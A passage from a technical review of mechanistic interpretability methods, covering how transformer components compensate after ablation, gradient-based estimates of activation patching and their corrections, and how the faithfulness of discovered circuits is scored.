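|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Relay | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

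The effects of the suppressor and the backup both rise by 0.4, as the suppressor's stops being harmful and the backup's becomes helpful. Both count as counterweights, so the formula covers backup heads as well as released suppression.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, varying the signal of two heads that copy the right name. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the formula, all with a negative γ. Five of those seven were backup heads, and a sixth was another head that copies the right name. The most negative γ was −0.89, for a head that suppresses whatever name the model is about to predict. The next most negative was −0.13.

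### Released suppression and backup as separate amounts

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the two kinds of response. They zero-ablated groups of heads that retrieve the right name and split the resulting fall in the logit difference, H, as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. R is the gain from heads that normally suppress the right name but now suppress it less. B is the net gain from all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

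When researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits. Backup accounted for 0.51 of this and released suppression for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The split is exact by definition, but it depends on which heads the researchers classify as suppressors, because any suppressor they miss counts towards backup.

They then compared six Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the heads that suppress the answer normally subtracted 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model could recover much more by reducing that suppression.

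To check that the responses really protected the answer, Gupta and colleagues froze the responding heads at their normal outputs and repeated a somewhat larger ablation:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
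| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing the heads increased the damage in all three models. Released suppression provided most of the protection in the smallest model, while the backup heads mattered more in the two larger ones. These numbers aren't exact shares, since freezing a head also affects the components after it. In the 2.8B model, the final fall was twice the contribution removed.

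The title's claim that bigger models are more brittle applies to removing heads that the task depends on, as Gupta and colleagues did. When Gromov and colleagues removed the whole layers that looked least important, larger and deeper models were generally less affected.

### Correction in ordinary runs

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for opposition between layers without ablating any. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one added. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

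To test whether the next layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the next layer's input. The correction grew almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, some layers, especially early ones, wrote in the missing layer's direction instead of against it. This looks like compensation, but they warn that it could have a different cause.

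They suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. For example, when the input is a long number, one layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this idea directly.

### Whether the accounts conflict

These studies measured different things, but their results are mostly consistent. Patrawala and colleagues measured the direction of whole layers' outputs, Ahmad and colleagues measured how single components' effects on a verdict change with a controlled signal, and Gupta and colleagues divided up the total repair after an ablation. All three found components that partly cancel earlier ones in the intact network, as McGrath and colleagues had in the late MLPs.

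The apparent disagreement about backup is mostly about wording. Gupta and colleagues count a head that starts helping as backup, while Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight if its help grows steadily as the core's signal weakens. The results would conflict if backup heads didn't help until the signal was nearly gone, but Ahmad and colleagues' lines are evidence against that for most of the heads they tested. Two of the seven backup heads they tested barely responded, so their formula doesn't explain those heads' role.

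Correction between neighbouring layers can't fully explain compensation. Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in GPT-2, yet GPT-2 small has backup heads, and GPT-2 XL restored nearly a logit in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

The estimates for normalisation differ more clearly. Rushing and Nanda put its share of the repair at around 30%, Gupta and colleagues' numbers work out to about 14% in GPT-2 XL, and Ahmad and colleagues found at most 4.5% in the cases they checked. Part of the gap is probably because Rushing and Nanda tracked a single logit, whereas the 2026 studies used differences between logits, which are smaller. In the earlier example, where a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15, a 2% change restored 0.29. If the head contributed the same 0.5 to a logit difference of 3.5, the change would restore only 0.06. The type of ablation also matters, because zeroing a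 head often shortens the stream, while swapping in a value from a matched statement need not.

### What a single ablation can miss

In Pythia 410M, the ablated heads directly contributed 0.80 logits to the correct name, yet the model did slightly better without them. Ablation alone would make them look useless or even harmful. That conclusion is right for an engineer who wants to know whether the model can do this task without them, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the model normally finds the name.

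A single ablation is therefore likely to understate what a component usually does, because later components compensate for its loss. It can also overstate the component's role if later components fail on unfamiliar input. Comparing the ablation's effect with the component's direct contribution will often reveal the problem, and measuring how later components changed can show why it occurred. It also helps to ablate components together when they are likely to substitute for each other, as in the toy network with two redundant parts.

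Rushing and Nanda think the danger is smaller when finding circuits, since a researcher only has to decide whether each component belongs. A few components usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out after partial repair. Researchers are more likely to misclassify borderline components. McGrath and colleagues raise a further problem for automated searches that ablate one component after another. Each ablation changes how much the remaining components contribute, so later scores are measured on a network that already differs from the original.

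Duplicate kernels cause a similar problem. If an analyst drops one of them and retrains the predictor, the other takes on its weight and the accuracy barely changes, so the dropped kernel looks unimportant. This compensation requires retraining, because each kernel's term in a trained MKL predictor depends only on the input, and deleting one term leaves the others unchanged. If the two duplicates shared the weight equally, deleting one without retraining would remove half of their joint contribution.

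A transformer compensates without any change to its weights, because its later components take the altered stream as input. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict this response from the weights alone. A later component tended to have a larger γ when its input weights aligned better with the core neuron's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Gromov and colleagues' healed models are closer to the kernel case, since fine-tuning lets the remaining layers learn to replace the missing ones.

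## Gradient estimates of patching effects

Exact activation patching needs a separate run for every component. This is easy for the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, but Zhang and Wang count 32,491 edges in the same model, so patching each edge on 100 prompts would take over three million runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, when they counted each neuron separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt.

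Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. Zhang and Wang used it to score every edge of GPT-2 on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

### The estimate and its error

Let a be a component's output, δ the change that patching would make to it, and M the measured result, such as the logit difference. The exact effect of patching is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching assumes that M keeps changing at the rate it has at a:

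estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes with each entry of a. One backward pass computes it for every component, and the clean and corrupted runs give every δ. To score an edge, analysts multiply the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient of M with respect to the later component's input.

If M curves between a and a + δ, the estimate is wrong by

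exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. For smooth functions, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ, so the first term dominates when the patch is small.

For example, let M(a) = 2a − a². Its gradient is 2 − 2a and its second derivative is −2.

| Patch | Exact effect | Estimate | ½ δᵀHδ | Corrected estimate |
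|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| From 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The correction is exact here because M is quadratic, so its second-order expansion has no remainder. In the second row, the component accounts for the whole result, but its gradient estimate is zero because the curve is flat at a = 1.

The estimate avoids the scale problem of kernel weights, since doubling a component's output halves its gradient, but it doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. In the earlier OR network, y = min(1, a + b), each component's gradient is zero when both are present, as is the effect of removing either one.

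### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, replaces the gradient at a with its average along the straight path from a to a + δ. In the example, the gradient changes steadily between 2 and 0, so the average is 1 and both estimates are correct. For any smooth M, the estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows.

However, each component needs its own path. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching would take only one run per head, so this version saves no compute.

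Moving all the components along their paths together takes less compute, because it needs only one backward pass per step. But it measures each component's share of a joint change, not the effect of removing that component alone. In both the OR network and the AND network, y = ab, it gives each component ½, which is also its Shapley value.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses components. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the score of the first is 5 higher, which gives it 99.3% of the attention. Patching lowers the first position's score by 10, so its share falls to 0.7%. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 6.6 percentage points.

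One correction to the gradient estimate recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, then uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads together takes less compute than two extra runs.

The other cause is cancellation. If a neuron directly adds 10 to the result and later components respond by subtracting 9, its total effect is 1. If the gradient estimates that response as −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, so a 10% error in the response becomes a 90% error in the total. The studies of compensation found that later components often respond this way.

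To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute the estimates, and average their absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer and loses the sign of the effect. In Pythia 12B, it greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that the plain estimate had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so the plain estimate must have missed it for a different reason, perhaps because several indirect effects cancelled one another.

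They call the method with both fixes AtP*. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they compared methods by how many runs each needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Even plain attribution patching beat the alternatives, including patching components in random groups. AtP* also found components that the plain version missed. The second fix helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a neuron whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a clear effect on another. They tested how well the methods ranked components, but not how accurately they estimated the sizes of the effects.

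### Redundant attention

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe another way for the softmax to hide an effect. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Lowering one position's score moves attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same. If sⱼ is the attention on position j and gⱼ is the rate at which M changes with that attention, then the gradient for the position's score is

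sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the positions that receive attention are equally useful, every difference is zero, and so is the gradient. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this in every input they examined. Lowering the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each separately.

Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It computes the softmax gradient as if the attention were spread more evenly, so that positions with different information count for more.
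- It holds the normalisation factor fixed, as direct logit attribution does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

The halving corrects double counting. If a query is 4X and a key is 5X, their product is 20X². At X = 3 the product is 180, and setting X to zero removes all of it, but the gradient estimate of the loss is 360. Halving the estimate gives the right answer, but only because the replacement is zero. Patching X from 3 to 2 lowers the product by 100. The plain estimate is 120, and the halved one is 60, which is worse. The correction is also an oversimplification, according to Edin and colleagues, because a component may affect the query much more than the key.

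On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on one measure of faithfulness, against 0.93 for plain attribution patching and 1.56 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients. On a second measure, GIM and integrated gradients scored about the same. The softmax change may not account for most of GIM's improvement. In a related test that scored input words, removing it usually made little difference, while removing either of the other two changes often reduced faithfulness a lot. For Llama 3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, faithfulness fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the fixed normalisation.

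The softmax change also means that GIM estimates a different quantity. When two positions are redundant, the plain gradient correctly predicts that changing one score has no effect, whereas GIM estimates the effect of changing several scores at once. This probably explains why Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when they compared both with exact patching of single heads. But in another of their comparisons, GIM reduced the typical error over all the heads of Pythia 410M from 4.4% to 2.6%.

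### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's value backward, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it. If a unit computes 2x₁ + x₂ from inputs of 3 and 4, its value is 10, and a relevance of 10 splits into 6 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The conservation rule requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the same total.

A transformer needs special rules to keep that total because some of its steps are not sums. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones. Several hold part of a calculation constant, such as the normalisation factor, the attention weights, or the factor by which an activation function scales its input. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, divides relevance equally between quantities that the network multiplies together. GIM's halving follows the same rule.

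In the earlier example, holding a factor constant corrects the gradient estimate for the patch from 1 to 0 but not for the patch from 0 to 1. M(a) = 2a − a² equals a × (2 − a). At a = 1, the factor (2 − a) equals 1. If it is held at 1, the estimate is that patching a from 1 to 0 lowers M by 1, which is correct, whereas the ordinary gradient estimated no change. For the patch from 0 to 1, the factor is held at 2, so the estimated increase is 2, the same as with the ordinary gradient, but the true increase is 1.

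Scores that divide up a total, as Shapley values do, can't always predict the effect of removing one component, so conservation doesn't make the scores faithful.

Older forms of relevance propagation also had trouble with basic sanity checks. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that the heatmaps from some popular attribution methods hardly changed, so those heatmaps can't have depended much on what the networks had learned. Sixt and colleagues showed in 2020 that several relevance rules produced heatmaps that were nearly independent of a network's later layers. A method can pass such checks and still give wrong scores, so comparing the scores with the effects of interventions is a harder test.

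Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made that comparison. Their method, RelP, multiplies δ by the coefficient from relevance propagation instead of the gradient, and takes about as much computation as attribution patching. On 100 pairs of prompts from the name task, RelP tracked exact patching more closely than attribution patching did in models from four families. The largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

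A correlation this high means the relative sizes of the scores are about right, but the scores could still all be too large or too small. Because the rule holds attention weights constant, the scores would also leave out any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang estimate the error term ½ δᵀHδ directly. They need only the product of the Hessian H and δ, which takes one more backward pass, so they avoid computing the full Hessian, which would be impractical. For large patches, they divide δ into several steps and apply the correction at each one. In theory, doubling the number of steps cuts the bound on the remaining error to a quarter.

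The tests covered models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task, the greater-than task and fact completion. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
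|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |

On the name task in Llama, five steps removed 82% of the error. In Pythia 410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patch was so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly represented the rest of the path.

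The correction barely improved the estimates for facts, where Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompt by replacing one token with a random one. Curvature may not be the only source of error there. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases, but on the name task in Pythia 410M its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. So the estimates and the exact measurements probably differ in some other way that the paper doesn't identify.

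For a single head, even the one-step correction takes more compute than exact patching, so it saves time only if one calculation covers many heads. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by computing the product for all components at once. But the result includes interactions between components, which patching a single head doesn't involve. In the AND network, for example, attribution patching correctly estimates that removing *a* lowers the output by 1. Adding a correction computed for *a* and *b* together would change the estimate to ½.

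### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the response of later layers rather than from curvature at the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. When they used the activation function's curvature as the correction, the error exceeded 750%.

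That comparison could show a low correlation even if activation functions caused most of the error. A neuron's activation function adds g × f″ to the curvature of M, where f″ is the function's curvature and g is the rate at which M changes with the neuron's output. The tested correction uses f″ without g, which varies from neuron to neuron.

Their results for different types of component suggest that for neurons, they do:

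| Component | Model | Typical error | After one-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia 410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia 410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia 410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | Pythia 410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Whole MLP outputs | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect on the network as patching it just after. Yet the gradient estimate's typical error was 35% before the function and 4% after, so the activation function probably causes most of the larger error. Analysts can avoid this error with no downside by scoring the neuron's output, as Kramár and colleagues did. Zhang and Wang's explanation fits attention heads better, because a head's output has no activation function of its own.

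### Flagging unreliable estimates

The reliability score compares the size of the correction with the size of the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

For the patch from 0 to 1 in the earlier example, R is ½, and the error is indeed half the estimate. For the patch from 1 to 0, the estimate is zero, and Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite.

In Pythia 410M, a cut-off of 0.3 on R flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. R worked much better when the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects were excluded. It can still miss errors from the remainder term, because it measures curvature only at the starting point.

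Correcting only the flagged components can save compute. On the name task in GPT-2, a cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the compute. A cut-off of 0.3 saved more compute but reduced the typical error by only 10% to 30% in three models.

The correction also helped recover important heads. By exact patching, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest effect on the name task, and it belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77 and ranked it 27th. The reliability score flagged the head, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and its rank to 12th. Attribution patching found 19 of the top 20 heads by exact patching, and the corrected scores found all 20. On the greater-than task, the five-step correction raised the average overlap between the estimated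 and exact top five from 70% to 83%.

The correction hardly changed the overall ranking, so it mostly matters for heads near a cut-off. On facts, the uncorrected estimates were much less reliable, even for the most important heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated and exact sets of top five heads overlapped by only 46%.

### Two robot models

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared gradient estimates with exact patching in two models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by using synonyms, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. Then they restored the original attention output in one layer at a time and measured how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration.

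The estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects in GR00T N1.7, but the correlation in π0.5 was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. When an instruction gave the wrong direction, the exact effects of restoring several layers of π0.5 were clearly negative, meaning that the movement became more accurate, but the estimates for these layers were close to zero or slightly positive.

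Even without the changes of direction, the correlation for π0.5 was only 0.097, so the wrong signs weren't the only problem. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up as the effect passes through more layers. That doesn't explain why GR00T N1.7 did so well, and the models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Testing attribution patching only on GR00T would not have shown that it fails on π0.5.

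### When to check an estimate

Exact patching of the highest-ranked components will reveal any that the estimate overrated, but not important ones that it ranked low. To find these, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components. If the average result is about the same whether or not a component is in the subset, that component's effect is probably small. From these comparisons, they calculate an upper limit on the largest effect that the estimate could have missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong redundancy could make the limit misleading.

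Exactly measuring the patching effects of a few neurons can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. They patched a sample of neurons with large, medium and small estimates, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They used their remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

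The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues based the shift on the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. They also learned a correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. This correction reduced the error in average effects by at least 75% on facts, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5 7B. They attribute the increase to having measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large.

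Attribution patching is accurate enough to shortlist attention heads or neuron outputs, especially if the analyst then patches the shortlist exactly. It can replace exact patching for the remaining components if its estimates for a representative sample match the exact effects in sign and size, on the same model, task and type of corruption. The estimates are often poor for whole layers and the residual stream, but there are few enough of these to patch exactly in most studies.

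Any claim about one component needs an exact test, because estimates can be accurate on average and still be wrong for a single component, as they were for head 11. A claim that a component has no effect also needs an exact test, since saturation and cancellation can both produce an estimate near zero for a component that matters.

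## How the faithfulness of a selected circuit is scored

Accurate scores for single components don't show whether a set of them can carry out a behaviour together, because components interact. Researchers therefore also test whole circuits.

### From scores to a circuit

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe the usual procedure for edges:

1. Score every edge on each prompt and average the scores over the prompts.
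2. Rank the edges by the absolute value of their averages, and keep the highest until the circuit reaches a chosen size.
3. Prune the loose ends, which are edges into a component that sends nothing on, or out of a component that receives nothing.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, but fix every edge outside the circuit at its activation from the corrupted prompt.

The clean prompt can then affect the output only through the circuit. In GPT-2 small, a circuit with 1% of the edges has about 325 edges.

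Ranking edges by signed value instead of absolute value leaves out those that work against the right answer, so the circuit does the task better but describes the model less fully. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one competing team used a compromise. It dropped edges whose sign changed when it resampled the prompts, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful edges, and filled the rest by absolute value.

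Scoring components separately can misrank them when one component substitutes for another. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that on the name task in GPT-2 small, the heads that usually copy the name scored 0.14 and their backups scored 0.74. When they also averaged over runs that held some later heads at their normal outputs, which stopped those heads from compensating, the usual heads scored 1.16 and the backups scored 0.60.

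Their method, JuntaLearner, therefore learns a ranking by patching heads in sets, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAttr, which trains in the opposite direction. It keeps a set of components, patches everything else, and changes the size of the set at random from step to step. Each method produces a single ranking that an analyst can cut off at any size.

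### The faithfulness ratio

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score a circuit by the share of the model's behaviour that it recovers:

faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

Each term is a logit difference, usually an average over many prompts. A ratio of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated, and 1 means that it matches the full model. These invented cases show how the ratio behaves:

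| Case | Full model | All ablated | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit keeps most of the behaviour | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.9/3.4 = 0.85 |
| The circuit omits heads that suppress the right name | 3.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.4/3.4 = 1.29 |
| The model barely prefers the right name | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |

A ratio of 1.29 means that the circuit lacks something that normally works against the right answer, not that it explains more than all of the behaviour. The ratio of 5 is so high because the denominator is tiny. That circuit's logit difference is off from the full model's by only 0.4, while the circuit with a ratio of 0.85 is off by 0.5.

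Published ratios can be just as far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for a circuit in a small Pythia model and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Lowering the threshold for including components moved the ratio slowly and unevenly towards 1.

Even a ratio of 1 can be misleading, because errors can cancel. If a circuit omits one head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 0.5, the ratio may not change. Méloux and colleagues instead use circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. This avoids the problems caused by the ratio's denominator, but it doesn't measure changes in the right answer's lead.

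### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the name task against two further criteria. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit.

A circuit C is complete if removing any subset K of its components has nearly the same result in the circuit as in the full model M, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is always small. It is minimal if, for every component v, there is a subset K of the other components such that removing v after K makes a large difference, measured by |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

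The earlier OR network, y = min(1, a + b), shows why faithfulness isn't enough. A circuit that contains only *a* outputs 1, as the full network does, so its ratio is 1. But removing *a* from both lowers the circuit's output to 0 and leaves the full network's at 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding *b* makes it complete. Removing either component alone now changes nothing, which makes both look unnecessary, but removing *a* after *b* lowers the output from 1 to 0. The definition of minimality allows for such cases by including K.

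Checking every subset is impractical. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them or search for the worst ones. A passing result therefore covers only the subsets they tried.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. (Their version of the ratio doesn't subtract the logit difference of the ablated model.) Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure:

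| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the average activations | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

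The drop from using another prompt's activations was statistically significant for head ablation but not for edge ablation. The score was also higher when the right name was the second of the two names in the sentence.

The result for edges is the most awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, and the test that best matches this description gives a score well over 100%. Edge tests don't always give higher scores, though. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

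The order of averaging and dividing matters because prompts with small logit differences produce large percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In real data, a few prompts can have percentages in the tens of thousands.

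Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other published circuits. One recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and it did far worse when ablation used activations from another prompt instead of average activations. With average activations, a fully ablated model still gets about a third of the answers right by chance. Activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport favor a wrong answer, so the fully ablated model gets none right, and the circuit has to overcome a misleading signal rather than just supply a missing one.

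Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, because zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, also requires the circuit to predict that a name comes next. A score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the circuit was tested.

### Hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three strict tests:

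- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should do better than the full model about half the time, with 40% to 60% allowed.
- **Independence:** after the researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's performance from prompt to prompt should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

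The tests covered six circuits, two of them in networks built by Tracr, a program that writes a known algorithm directly into a transformer's weights.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
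| Name task, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than task, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test does not establish that a circuit is ideal. Both tests treat the circuit as ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass because too few prompts were used to expose a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest would pass.

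The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it would classify both parts of an OR network as unnecessary. To see whether this explained the failures, Shi and colleagues removed many edges together, starting with the least important. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the name circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Much of the greater-than circuit was therefore unnecessary by this measure.

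The two GPT-2 circuits did better against random circuits, and both were significantly more faithful than random ones with 90% of the model's edges. This rules out luck, but the test is easier than the 90% suggests. If a task needs 20 particular edges, a random 90% of the edges will include all of them only about 12% of the time.

In removal tests that replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, ablating only the name circuit or the greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. A network with a mix of clean and corrupted activations can evidently do worse than one with only corrupted activations, so a large drop after removing a circuit doesn't by itself show that the circuit is the right one.

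### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods of finding circuits. It covers four language models and several tasks, including the name task, arithmetic and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and the benchmark plots the faithfulness ratio against size. It then summarises the curve in two ways:

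- CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. CPR is suited to finding the components that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including the components that make the right answer less likely.

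In the original tests, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. Its CMD on the name task was 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the model, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, it was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B. So these methods can find circuits that closely match a model's average behaviour on simple tasks, but they do less well on harder ones.

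In September 2026 the edge version of MAttr led the public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The full model would score 1, so MAttr's circuits typically favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit, so very high ratios at some circuit sizes can hide low ones at others. They also point out that large circuits dominate the area under the curve. A random ranking gains about 0.25 just from circuit sizes between 50% and 100% of the network.

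Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MAttr's circuits of heads and MLPs on twelve combinations of model and task, and found that most of its lead in CPR came from ratios above 1. Its average CMD works out to 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. By that measure, MAttr's circuits are further from the full model than Mueller and colleagues' random circuits, although the random circuits consisted of edges rather than heads and MLPs. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped the ratio at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, MAttr did better than JuntaLearner. So MAttr finds small circuits that recover the behaviour, but a CPR of 5.6 is a poor measure of how well they recover it.

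Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises a method for correctly ranking harmful components highly, because including them lowers the ratio. The objection is strongest for small circuits, which may contain a suppressing head but not yet the heads it normally counteracts.

### Removing the circuit instead of the rest

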